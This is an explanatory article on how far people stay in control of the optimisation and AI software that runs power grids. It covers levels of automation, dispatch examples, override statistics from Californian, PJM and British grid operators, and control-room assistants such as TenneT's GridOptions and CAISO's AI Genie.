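# Human oversight when optimisation software runs energy and resource systems

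## What does it mean for a person to be in the loop?

Human oversight of energy and resource systems means that people direct, supervise and correct the software that helps to run power grids, reservoirs and similar networks. Grid companies used mathematical optimisation to choose which power stations run long before the present wave of artificial intelligence, and have since added machine learning, largely for forecasting. Developers now also offer AI systems that advise the people on shift, and in some cases act. The usual assurance is that a human remains "in the loop", a phrase that covers several arrangements, some of which leave the person very little to decide.

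Electricity is hard to store in bulk, so production and consumption on a grid have to match from second to second. A grid operator, such as ERCOT for most of Texas or RTE in France, keeps them in balance. Its control-room operators work in shifts around the clock. They watch the frequency, the voltages and the loading of the lines, answer alarms, telephone power stations and neighbouring grids, and order equipment on or off. Much of their routine work is dispatch, which means telling power plants and batteries how much to produce or absorb in the next interval, often five minutes. In North America, control-room operators need a certificate from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards.

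### What an optimisation system does

An optimisation system is software that searches for the plan that scores best on a stated goal within stated limits. The quantities it can set are the decision variables. The quantity it minimises or maximises, such as total cost, is the objective. A limit that the plan must not break, such as the capacity of a power line, is a constraint.

Take a town that needs 100 megawatts (MW) for the next hour; the figures are invented. A distant coal plant sells power at €40 per megawatt-hour, over a line that can carry at most 70 MW. A gas plant in the town can make up to 80 MW at €90. With *c* for the coal plant's output and *g* for the gas plant's, the task is:

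minimise 40*c* + 90*g*
subject to *c* + *g* = 100, 0 ≤ *c* ≤ 70, 0 ≤ *g* ≤ 80

The best plan is *c* = 70 and *g* = 30, which costs €5,500 for the hour. The cheap plant generates as much as the line allows, and gas covers the rest.

If an engineer raises the line limit from 70 to 80 MW, the bill falls by €500 because ten megawatts move from gas to coal, but the line runs hotter, with less margin for a fault. Suppose instead that a manager replaces cost with carbon dioxide as the objective. If coal emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and gas 0.4, the best plan becomes *c* = 20 and *g* = 80, which emits 50 tonnes instead of 75 and costs €8,000. The plants, the line and the software are the same in both cases. Real dispatch problems have the same structure, with thousands of variables and many more kinds of constraint.

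A predictive machine-learning model instead takes past data and returns an estimate, such as that the town will need 100 MW at six o'clock. Training it is also an optimisation, but it minimises forecasting error rather than the cost of running a grid. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes both kinds of use: better forecasts, and decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends but does not act. A forecast enters the dispatch problem as a constraint, so if the town turns out to need 110 MW, a plan built on *c* + *g* = 100 is 10 MW short, however good the search was.

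An AI agent plans and carries out several steps with software tools. An agent told to relieve the line might look up the weather, rerun the forecast, change a limit in the optimisation system, run it, and send the result to the plants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that act across multiple steps among the reasons oversight needs new forms. In the town, a person who approves only the final step may be approving a plan whose line limit the agent changed two steps earlier.

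All of this also applies to systems that don't use AI. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts systems that run on fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic as automated decision-making. The EDPS supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.

### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose the coal plant's line overheats at five past six and its safe limit drops from 70 to 50 MW. Within seconds, the optimisation system finds a new plan in which each plant supplies 50 MW.

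With a human in the loop, the software shows its plan to a control-room operator and changes nothing until she accepts it. If she is on the telephone for four minutes, the line stays overloaded during that time. With a human on the loop, the software sends the new outputs to both plants at once, while the operator watches the change and can cancel it. With the human out of the loop, the software does the same, but nobody can intervene in time. An operator who is in the room is still out of the loop if the action is over before she could read the message.

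These definitions follow those in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), which bases the choice between approval and supervision on timing. Approval suits separate actions that are far apart in time, such as planning a route. Supervision suits cases where people may decide too slowly and not every action needs their consent.

Sources disagree on what "in the loop" means. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a study of defence and transport, reserves the term for constant, uninterrupted physical control, something like driving a car. An operator who only approves the software's proposals would not qualify. The approval-based definition fits grids better, since control-room operators mostly order discrete changes rather than steer continuously. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is looser about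 timing. It does not class an automated credit decision as "out of the loop" as long as a human can override it afterwards. That may be enough for a loan, which a bank can still grant a week later, but a late override cannot undo a power cut, so on a grid an override counts only if it comes in time.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, are among the researchers who would give up the metaphor altogether. They point out that in a control loop, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machinery. They argue that most decision software has no such return path, and that calling it a loop mainly serves to reassure. A grid does have a return path, since meters report the line's loading, commands go to the plants, and the meters report the result. The metaphor therefore fits a control room better than the systems they criticise. Their other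 complaint applies fully to grids. "On the loop" usually means that a person could intervene but need not, and the phrase doesn't specify what that person can see, when she can step in, or whether stepping in would have any effect.

### Finer scales of automation

Decision support leaves the action to the control-room operator, while under direct control the software sends commands to equipment without waiting for approval. Many arrangements lie between the two, and a label such as "co-pilot" does not show whether the software waits for approval.

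The ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles, define the person's role. As later work usually presents them, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers options at level 2, narrows them at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 it acts and then reports. At level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

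At Level 5, a human is in the loop. Level 6 is harder to classify. If the town's new plan takes effect after sixty seconds unless the operator objects, her silence counts as consent, even if she spent that minute on the telephone. A supplier could call this human approval, which would be misleading but not quite false.

A single number also hides how much the level of automation can vary within one system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allows each its own level. A control room can automate almost all of its measurement gathering and much of its forecasting, have software suggest a plan, and still leave every command to a person. A one-number scale would give that room a middling score,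 which would not show that measurement is almost fully automated while a person still issues every command.

The revised model also has critics. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a position paper by the engineer David Kaber, call the predictive value of such models questionable and doubt that levels of automation help anyone design or run highly automated systems. Sheridan himself later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the published levels. In grid research, *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) starts from a comparable scale for public transport but moves away from it, arguing that an assistant should strengthen the operators' own expertise and leave them in control. The operators also keep responsibility in that design. The scales remain useful as descriptions but are a weaker guide to what a person on shift will manage to do.

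### Five places where a person can stand

All these schemes describe who does what once somebody has posed the problem, but not who decided that the town should minimise cost. To account for that decision, it helps to distinguish five points at which a person can decide something.

| Place | What the person decides | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Which quantity the software minimises or maximises | Cost or carbon dioxide |
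| Setting the constraints | Which limits no plan may break | 70 or 80 MW on the line |
| Approving a plan | Whether a proposed plan takes effect | Accepting 50 MW from each plant |
| Stopping an action | Whether an action already under way continues | Cancelling the change while the plants adjust |
| Reviewing afterwards | Whether past decisions were sound, and what to change | Asking next morning why the line overheated |

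A human in the loop approves the software's decisions, a human on the loop can stop them, and a human out of the loop does neither but may still have written the software's objective. Several recent works broaden oversight to include this kind of indirect role. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to requirements, design, deployment, operations and governance. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three types of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, developers monitor behaviour across many outputs and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

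The EDPS accepts that people can exercise judgement at the design stage or in later audits, but considers real-time oversight the most consequential because it is the last chance to act before an output takes effect. That seems right for benefit claims and medical diagnoses, but is less convincing for a grid, where some actions finish in a fraction of a second, before anyone could intervene. Any control people have over such actions comes from setting the objective and constraints beforehand, or from changing them after a review.

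A person can have a say at one point in the process and not at another. The operator who approves 70 MW of coal and 30 MW of gas makes a real but narrow decision. She could have refused that plan, but she never saw the one that emits a third less carbon dioxide, because someone else had chosen cost as the objective, perhaps years earlier.

People also commonly control a system without approving each action. Engineers decide in advance at what current a protective relay should disconnect a line, and the relay then does so automatically. People set the threshold with care and can check the record afterwards. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* uses the terms "indirect control" and "control by design" for control that people build into a system ahead of time.

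People can also keep the formal power to approve decisions without exercising it in practice. From 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, used a tool called HART that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. The EDPS reports that officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. When people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias), the EDPS regards the decision as in effect automated. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the software as if it were acting alone. By that standard, a control room whose operators accept nearly every proposed plan might need review, although the acceptance rate alone would prove little because the plans may be good.

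A stop button alone does not enable a person to stop an action. According to Gaube and colleagues, the person must understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough causal influence to change it. People without that influence bear responsibility for harm they cannot prevent. The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 lacked much of the understanding they needed. According to the EDPS, software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots, who had poor training and little information about how it worked, hesitated or struggled to override it.

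Having people scrutinise a system is no better if they have no authority over how it is used. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Of the five places, practitioners expect to give up approval first. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants agreed that having a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to having a human on the loop. One participant, speaking about the energy industry, supported the present arrangement "wholeheartedly" but expected companies to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. These interviews record expectations, not practice. The change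 would also remove only the control-room operator's approval of each plan. The people who choose the objective and the line limits, few of whom work in the control room, would still do so.

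## Which electricity decisions are already made without asking a person?

Automatic equipment makes most electricity decisions, if one counts them by number. On a large grid, it disconnects faulty lines, corrects the frequency and sets the output of power plants all day without asking a person. People approve some of the slower decisions, such as when a line may close for repairs, and they choose the equipment's settings and limits.

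The fastest decisions depend on frequency, the number of cycles alternating current completes per second. It should be 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When customers draw more power than plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

| Decision | Time available | What goes in | What comes out | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line (protective relay) | About a tenth of a second | Current and voltage on the line | A signal that opens a circuit breaker | Set the thresholds |
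| Slowing a fall in frequency (governor) | Seconds | Turbine speed | More steam, water or fuel | Set the strength of the response |
| Automatic load shedding | Around a second | Frequency | Disconnected customers | Set the thresholds and choose the circuits |
| Restoring the frequency (automatic generation control) | A few seconds | Frequency and plant outputs | Small changes to plants' targets | Watch, and can suspend it |
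| Dispatch | About five minutes | Offers, forecast demand, plant and line limits | Output targets and prices | Approve, or watch and block, depending on the grid |
| Day-ahead scheduling | Hours | Offers, forecasts and planned outages | Tomorrow's running plants, hour by hour | Set the limits and add plants |
| Outage planning | Days to months | Owners' requests and network studies | Permission to switch equipment off | Approve |

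Little of this involves AI in the current sense. James Watt fitted governors to steam engines in the 1780s, engineers were protecting power lines with electromechanical relays early in the twentieth century, and linear programming, the mathematics behind most dispatch software, dates from the 1940s. In its 2025 review of machine learning, ERCOT listed two tools already in use in Texas, neither of which dispatches power plants. One forecasts the charge of batteries and the consumption of large flexible customers, and the other flags unusual prices.

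### Faster than a person can react

If a branch touches a power line, the current jumps, and a protective relay opens a circuit breaker before the fault can burn equipment or destabilise distant generators. Many relays then close the breaker again after a short pause, in case the branch has fallen clear. The control-room operator usually learns of the fault from an alarm after these steps are finished.

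A governor at a single power plant measures the turbine's speed and opens the fuel or steam valve when the turbine slows. Engineers set how strongly it reacts, which is called droop. With a common droop of 5%, a 5% fall in frequency would raise the plant's output by its whole capacity, and smaller falls raise it proportionately. If the frequency drops from 60 to 59.94 Hz, which is 0.1%, a 300 MW plant with spare capacity adds 2% of its capacity, or 6 MW. Thousands of megawatts of plant reacting in this way can stop a fall in frequency within seconds, without any action by control room staff.

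ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), a training course for companies in the Texas market, lists the grid frequencies that trigger automatic responses in that state. Plants that sell reserve power for this purpose start responding when the frequency falls to 59.983 Hz. At 59.85 Hz, a faster reserve responds within 15 cycles, or a quarter of a second. At 59.70 Hz, relays act within half a second to disconnect large customers who have sold the grid operator the right to cut their power.

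If the frequency keeps falling, other relays cut off some customers, without their agreement, to save the rest of the grid. This is called automatic load shedding, and no person is involved when the relays act. Engineers choose the thresholds and circuits beforehand, and so in effect choose which neighbourhoods lose power first.

Governors stop a fall in frequency, and automatic generation control then brings it back to 60 Hz by slightly raising or lowering the targets of selected plants. ERCOT runs this control every four seconds, or 21,600 times a day. The software divides the correction among plants that have sold this service, in proportion to how much each has sold and regardless of price. Control-room operators watch the result and can intervene if the control goes wrong, but they could not approve each correction.

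Under the market rules, a company that ignores these targets may have to pay unless its error helps the grid, so it has a financial reason to follow the software. In one of the course's exercises, a plant with a target of 50 MW produces 57 MW, which is outside its 5 MW tolerance. Its owner pays a charge if the frequency is 60.020 Hz, because the grid already has slightly too much power. The owner pays nothing if the frequency is 59.940 Hz, because the grid is short of power and the extra output helps.

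### Dispatch every five minutes

Dispatch is where optimisation enters. Let *p*ᵢ be the output of plant *i*, *c*ᵢ its cost per megawatt-hour, *P*ᵢ its capacity and *D* the demand. In its simplest form the problem is:

minimise Σ *c*ᵢ*p*ᵢ
subject to Σ *p*ᵢ = *D*, and 0 ≤ *p*ᵢ ≤ *P*ᵢ for every plant

Suppose demand is 500 MW. Plant A can produce 300 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, plant B 300 MW at $40, and plant C 200 MW at $90. The cheapest plan takes 300 MW from A and 200 MW from B, leaves C idle, and costs 300 × $20 + 200 × $40 = $14,000 an hour.

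Now a control-room operator sees smoke from a wildfire near the line from B and limits that line to 150 MW. The software keeps A at 300 MW, lowers B to 150 MW and takes the missing 50 MW from C, the most expensive plant, which was not in use before. The cost rises by $2,500 to 6,000 + 6,000 + 4,500 = $16,500 an hour. The operator caused these changes by setting a constraint, but the software chose each plant's output. Her limit also raises the price, because supplying one more megawatt to the customers now costs $90 an hour instead of $40.

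On a real network, power from one plant spreads over many lines, so a limit seldom applies to a single plant. For each line at risk, the software adds a constraint of the form Σ *s*ᵢ*p*ᵢ ≤ *F*, where *F* is the line's limit, *p*ᵢ is plant *i*'s output, and *s*ᵢ, the shift factor, is the share of any extra output from plant *i* that flows over that line. If B's shift factor is 0.6, lowering B by 10 MW takes 6 MW off the line. According to ERCOT, before each dispatch run in Texas, another program combines live measurements, a model of the network and a list of possible equipment failures to work out which constraints apply. So software often generates the constraints too, from ratings and lists that engineers maintain.

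The costs *c*ᵢ come from offers that the plants' owners submit. An owner whose plant sits behind a bottleneck could ask almost any price, since nobody else can supply the customers there. The Texas software therefore solves the problem twice in each five-minute cycle. The first solution produces a reference price, and the second caps offers that could exploit a bottleneck. The software can therefore lower a seller's offer mid-cycle, under a rule that people wrote years earlier.

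Whether anyone approves the result varies by grid. In Texas, the output targets and prices go over a data link to the companies that represent the plants, and the training course describes no step at which a person accepts them. The control-room operator is on the loop, able to intervene but not asked to approve each target. A person could not check every target anyway, because the software runs 288 times a day and ERCOT's machine-learning review lists about 1,250 generating units.

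At CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, staff review the results before they go out and can block them, according to its market-monitoring department's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). The instructions take effect unless someone objects, which is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The software can also block its own result when the figures cross a preset threshold, for example if demand appears to halve within one interval.

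PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., had a person approve the software's solutions. Its staff training slides, *SCED Case Input Bias* (2020), describe how the software solved the problem for about ten minutes ahead under three assumptions about demand. A dispatcher then approved one of the three solutions by choosing a minus, a zero or a plus, ideally every five minutes. In May 2020 dispatchers approved 9,416 solutions, an average of one every 4.7 minutes, and chose the middle one 51% of the time.

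PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2021) records new rules for this process. An unofficial copy of the manual, PS-Wiki's *Real Time Energy Market*, still ties prices to the latest approved solution, so approval is probably still required. Dispatchers had a real choice in 2020, since they picked an alternative about half the time. But they were judging total demand for the whole region, and approving a solution also set the output of each plant.

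### Tomorrow's plants and next month's repairs

Large power plants can take hours to start, so grid operators decide the day before which ones will run. This adds a yes-or-no variable *u*ᵢ for each plant, equal to 1 if it runs and 0 if it does not. With *f*ᵢ for the fixed cost of starting and running the plant and *m*ᵢ for its minimum output, the problem for a single hour becomes:

minimise Σ (*f*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ*p*ᵢ)
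subject to Σ *p*ᵢ = *D*, and *m*ᵢ*u*ᵢ ≤ *p*ᵢ ≤ *P*ᵢ*u*ᵢ for every plant

A hundred plants allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, more than 10³⁰, and a plant started at six may also have to run until noon. People leave the choice to software because there are so many combinations. Time is a lesser problem, since companies in PJM's area submit offers by 11:00 and PJM publishes the results by 13:30 (PJM, 2025). Another run then checks whether enough plants will be available.

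People have more say over what goes into the calculation. PJM sets limits for each plant, such as its start-up time and how often it may start in a day. An owner who thinks a plant cannot meet them must send documents by the end of February, and PJM accepts or rejects the request by mid-April. It considers physical reasons, such as worn metal or the terms of a gas pipeline contract, and disregards economic ones. These limits are constraints, as described in the previous section, and the software applies them every day once people have settled them.

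Closer to delivery, software also starts plants. In New York, a program decides whether to start or stop units 15 or 30 minutes ahead, depending on how fast they can respond. The tariff of the state's grid operator, NYISO, calls these decisions "binding". The program aims to minimise the total cost of production, as bid by sellers, over the next two and a half hours. People have a larger role in Great Britain, where the National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances the grid. NESO plans when plants connect and disconnect, and its staff enter those decisions into the dispatch optimiser through what it describes as a manual process.

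Outage planning relies on people more than any other step on the ladder. The owner of a line or power station asks to take it out of service, and engineers study whether the grid could survive a failure elsewhere while it is out. They then approve the request, refuse it or move the date. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki, who directs power-systems research at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, lists these studies among the manual tasks that new tools could automate, with a target of 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes. Automating the studies would not by itself automate the decision to approve an outage.

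Once approved, an outage limits every decision made on a shorter timescale. *Markets and Pricing* (Ferris, 2026) lists planned outages of lines and power plants among the inputs to New England's electricity market. An engineer who approves taking a line out of service for the second week of May changes what the dispatch software can do in each of that week's 2,016 five-minute intervals.

### What control-room operators still decide

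On a quiet day, much of the operators' work is manual adjustment. They correct the demand forecast, tighten or relax a line's limit, and order individual plants to run when the optimisation has missed something. In the example with plants A, B and C, an operator who expects 50 MW more demand than forecast changes *D* from 500 to 550. If the line from B is unrestricted, the software then raises B from 200 to 250 MW.

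In Texas, ERCOT's dispatch software calls on reserve plants that are already running, but a control-room operator has to send the instruction to those that are switched off.

Switching means opening and closing breakers to reroute power or make a line safe for repair crews. Operators follow a written sequence, often while on the phone with people at the site, because closing a breaker too early can kill someone. Protective relays only disconnect equipment or try to reconnect it after a brief fault, so people still handle planned rearrangements of the network.

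Emergency declarations are human decisions too. North America has three levels of energy emergency alert. At the first, all available generation is in use or committed. At the second, the grid operator calls on customers to reduce their use, including those with contracts to do so. At the third, involuntary cuts are imminent or already under way. Control-room operators can order these cuts while the frequency is still normal. People then decide to shed load, although they usually follow a plan that sets which customers are cut off first.

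Kroposki says operators most need help during emergencies. Even ordinary bad weather can set off many alarms, and he cites a rate of 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Using the psychologist Gary Klein's account of rapid decisions, he explains that operators cope by recognising a situation as similar to one they have met before and starting from the response that worked then. Other experts, who have more time, compare far more options.

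After a blackout, operators rather than software decide the order in which the grid is restored. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so the operators begin with the few that can start alone. They energise one line at a time, reconnect customers in small blocks so that demand never exceeds supply, and join the separately powered sections, called islands, once their frequencies match. Dispatch software is of limited use at this stage because it depends on a connected grid with working measurements. Relays and governors still protect and steady each island automatically.

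### How often people override the software

Published figures on overrides are scarce, and the available ones measure different things. Some of the best come from California. In 2025, manual orders that bypassed the optimisation accounted for 0.41% of the electricity used in CAISO's own area, up from 0.34% in 2024. Most of that energy came from plants that staff had told to start or stay on at minimum output, largely to support the voltage. Only 13% of it, or about 0.05% of consumption, was extra output priced above the market price. The main recorded reason for this extra output was testing new plants, rather than disagreement with the software.

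Operators also intervene by blocking the software's results. In California, they blocked the complete result of a five-minute run fewer than 90 times in any quarter from 2023 to 2025, out of roughly 26,000 runs per quarter, although the number of blocked results rose by a third in 2025. They also cancelled single instructions to start, stop or reconfigure a plant. In 2025, 63% of these cancellations kept a plant from shutting down. CAISO's reasons include faulty measurements and gaps in the software's model of a plant. For example, the software has trouble with pumped storage, which stores energy by pumping water uphill.

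These numbers understate human supervision because they leave out operators' changes to the software's inputs. For the hour from six to seven in the evening, when solar power fades, Californian operators raised the demand forecast by an average of about 1,400 MW in the 15-minute market, which schedules plants shortly before the five-minute dispatch, and by about 430 MW in the five-minute market. The larger adjustment is several times the output of plant B in the example. It happens routinely, and it contributed to higher prices in the 15-minute market. The software's choices are then consistent with the adjusted forecast, so none of them counts as an override.

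The PJM figures have the same weakness. PJM's statistics for May 2020 show that the middle solutions already contained a manual correction, which averaged −186 MW and ranged from −2,500 to +1,500 MW. An acceptance rate of 51% therefore does not mean that people left 51% of the forecasts untouched, because a dispatcher who approved the middle solution also accepted that correction.

In Great Britain, the usual measure is the skip rate. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as an instruction sent at a higher price than an available alternative. Owners of large batteries have complained about skips for years. Energy-Storage.news' *UK: High BM skip rate for BESS bemoaned as H1 revenues crash* reported an average rate of 80% for large batteries between November 2022 and May 2023. A trade association blamed outdated computer systems and manual processes. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery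 storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) gives 49% for batteries in the first half of 2025 and 38% a year later. Methods have changed, so the older figure may not be comparable.

Skips don't measure how often staff override the software, because the control room may pass over a cheap battery that is behind a congested line or has too little charge, and the software may never have proposed it. The trend is still relevant to human control. NESO's *Dispatch efficiency beyond energy* credits the improvement in 2026 to better control-room tools that help staff dispatch plants in order of price. Fewer skips may therefore partly reflect closer agreement between people and software, but the skip rate alone cannot show whether they agree for good reasons.

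The control room's workload is a reason to automate. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, reports that the control room took over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or about one every 13 seconds. He does not say what share of them software proposed. NESO told market participants that it has split the work by grouping plants and batteries into zones, partly to keep it manageable. It has also put an engineer on duty around the clock just for batteries.

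It also planned a larger change from April 2026. According to Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026*, control-room engineers were to set the limit for a congested part of the network, and an optimiser would find the cheapest dispatch within it. The stated aim was to reduce manual intervention. A British engineer would then enter a limit and let the software dispatch the plants, as the operator did with the line from plant B.

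## How far has AI moved from advising operators to acting itself?

In most control rooms, AI still only advises. Grid operators and research laboratories have built tools that propose switching plans, sort alarms or run studies on request, and a person decides what to do with the results. The clearest exception is Switzerland, where since May 2025 the national grid operator, Swissgrid, has let software call up most of the country's balancing energy without waiting for approval. Software acts alone more often outside the control room, for example in data-centre cooling and battery trading.

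### Switching plans for the Dutch grid

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions to relieve overloaded lines by changing how they connect at substations. In a substation, lines end at metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one bar to another. When operators open the coupler, they split the lines into two groups, and power takes different routes through the surrounding network. Switching costs almost nothing, while the usual alternative, redispatch, means paying one power plant to produce less and another to produce more.

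*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the tool. It covers nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks. Every evening, operators check whether the lines can carry the next day's forecast flows. They test the complete network (N-0) and then the network with any single element missing (N-1), because a line can fail without warning. GridOptions adds possible remedies to that check.

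The software first uses a simplified linear model of the grid to calculate the flows at each time step of the day under every permitted arrangement of the nine substations. An arrangement may have at most three open couplers, and each busbar must keep at least two lines. The software discards arrangements that would overload a line and favours those that stay usable for many hours. It then joins the remaining arrangements into strategies, each of which fixes the connections for a whole day. A shortest-path calculation, like the one in a route planner, finds the strategies with the lowest total cost.

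"Cost" here has nothing to do with money. It is a weighted sum of five quantities: line loading in the complete network, line loading after a failure, the number of times the arrangement changes, the number of open couplers, and the amount of switching each change requires. With only loading and switching, it would be:

cost = Σ (*w*₁*ℓ*ₜ + *w*₂*s*ₜ)

Here *ℓ*ₜ is the loading of the fullest line in period *t*, *s*ₜ is the number of switching operations, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights.

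Suppose, with invented figures, that arrangement A loads the fullest line to 70% in the morning, 110% at midday and 70% in the evening, while arrangement B loads it to 85%, 90% and 85%. A would overload the line at midday, so every workable plan uses B then. Keeping B all day gives a total loading of 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 2.60 and needs no switching. Using A, then B, then A again gives 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.70 = 2.30 but needs two operations. With *w*₁ = 1, a plan's score is its total loading plus *w*₂ for each operation, and the lowest score is best. Switching twice therefore beats keeping B all day if 2.30 + 2*w*₂ < 2.60, which means *w*₂ must be below 0.15. Using A only in the morning or only in the evening needs one operation and scores 2.45 + *w*₂, which is always halfway between the other two scores, so it never beats both. The value of *w*₂ depends on how much the operators mind extra switching,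 not on physics.

GridOptions draws many sets of weights at random, so both kinds of plan can reach the operator. That produces far more strategies than anyone could read, so the software groups those that use the same substations and picks representatives from each group, leaving 20 to 30 for a day. It then recalculates these with the detailed simulation program that TenneT's operators already use.

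The operator sees a table that compares the strategies hour by hour. It shows the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers, with warnings in yellow and red. One row shows the default, with every coupler closed, which operators prefer if it works. They can open any strategy to inspect individual lines and switches. The operator then chooses a strategy, possibly using information that arrived after the calculation, and nothing on the grid changes until staff do the switching.

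This gives the operator more than a yes-or-no decision. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It argues that showing people evidence for and against several options makes them less likely to rely on the software too much or too little. Viebahn, who works at TenneT, is an author of both papers, so this assessment is not independent. The studies in the next section examine how operators use such tools in practice.

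TenneT first deployed a fixed shortlist of strategies instead of the full search, because the search takes a long time to run and operators would have to understand an unfamiliar set of plans every day before they could safely use one. The daily run only calculates how the shortlisted strategies would perform under the new forecast. Engineers run the full search separately on past days and update the list about once a month, after evaluating new strategies with the operators. People therefore judge each strategy twice, once when it joins the list and again when an operator picks it. However, the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list.

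Viebahn and colleagues report that simple strategies often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, but they left a detailed analysis over many congested days to a later article. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) gives the same range, counts eight substations rather than nine, and notes that slow computation restricts the tool to planning a day ahead. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, October 2025), a thesis written with TenneT, still describes communication as one-way, because the tool supplies context and recommendations but operators cannot respond to it.

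GridOptions is AI only in a broad sense. Viebahn and colleagues describe a search that uses exhaustive calculation, random sampling and shortest-path algorithms, and they mention machine learning as one way to speed it up. So "AI in the control room" can refer to methods that grid engineers have known for decades.

Other grid operators are at a similar stage. NESO, the British grid operator, found comparable tools partly in operation at 13 transmission companies in Europe, Asia and the United States, but judged the technology immature. NESO reports that in most cases a support team has to run the simulations and then advise the control room. It estimates that moving towards full automation would cost £50–100 million over several years.

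### Assistants built on language models

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, generates likely text, so it can produce a plausible but false number. That is a serious fault if the number is the load on a power line. Developers of control-room assistants therefore tend to use the model to interpret questions and explain answers, and leave the calculations to conventional grid software.

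Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago, built *GridMind* on this principle. One AI agent schedules power plants, while another uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane, find equipment that could fail and trace how the outages might spread. Language models coordinate the agents, and tested tools do the calculations. The researchers ran GridMind on standard grid models with several language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and report consistently correct results. These test networks are much tidier than a real grid, where measurements fail and models go out of date. Argonne calls the system a co-pilot and a step towards a future control room.

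eGridGPT comes from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which has since become the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, combine a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of a grid on which software can try out an action first. The operator types a question, eGridGPT calls on the relevant tools, and the display changes to suit the answer. The report asks for rigorous testing and human oversight.

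In June 2026, Choi (2026) presented a narrower application in *Control Room of the Future*, an alarm dashboard with an AI model that runs on the utility's own premises. Alarms are a sensible place to begin, given how many can arrive in an hour of bad weather. Choi also lists obstacles to wider use: confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of AI training, security rules keep utilities off the cloud, and a model may never have been exposed to the extreme events in which operators most need help. He also asks whether NERC certification, which human operators in North America already need, would apply to AI.

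CAISO, the Californian grid operator, uses AI agents daily to help staff review outage requests. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that CAISO's reliability service for much of the western United States receives more than 700 new requests a day. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time, or roughly three and a half minutes per request.

The system, AI Genie, divides the work among several agents. One prepares a nightly report that flags anomalies, another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts when conditions change. The nightly run reviews more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, checking how each outage appears in the grid model and might affect the market. The system does not approve outages; according to Khuhro, reviewers see the evidence behind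 each recommendation and keep the final authority.

Khuhro is a senior vice-president of OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO, so these are a supplier's claims. He reports time saved but gives no rate of missed problems. At a conference panel he describes, someone asked how to test for critical events that a model overlooks. The speakers suggested comparing the model's output with that of classical methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. That check becomes weaker if reviewers get used to reading only the requests the agents flag.

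The French grid operator, RTE, is at an earlier stage. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, connected AI agents to RTE's simulation software. An engineer might ask what happens if a certain line disconnects. A planning agent breaks the request into steps, the engineer validates the plan, and other agents run the simulations. In preliminary tests on standard networks and full-size French ones, an agent loaded a network, set up the failures and retrieved the results. Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how reliably it does this.

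Their design deals with the risk raised earlier, that a person approves only the last step after an agent has changed something along the way. The agents show their choices as they work and ask for validation before starting a new round of actions. Engineers can also export the study as ordinary program code and check it. One weakness is that the software first filters out limit violations that it classes as unimportant. This is hard to avoid because a full set of results is too large for a language model to process at once. An engineer can request the details, but would first have to suspect that something is missing.

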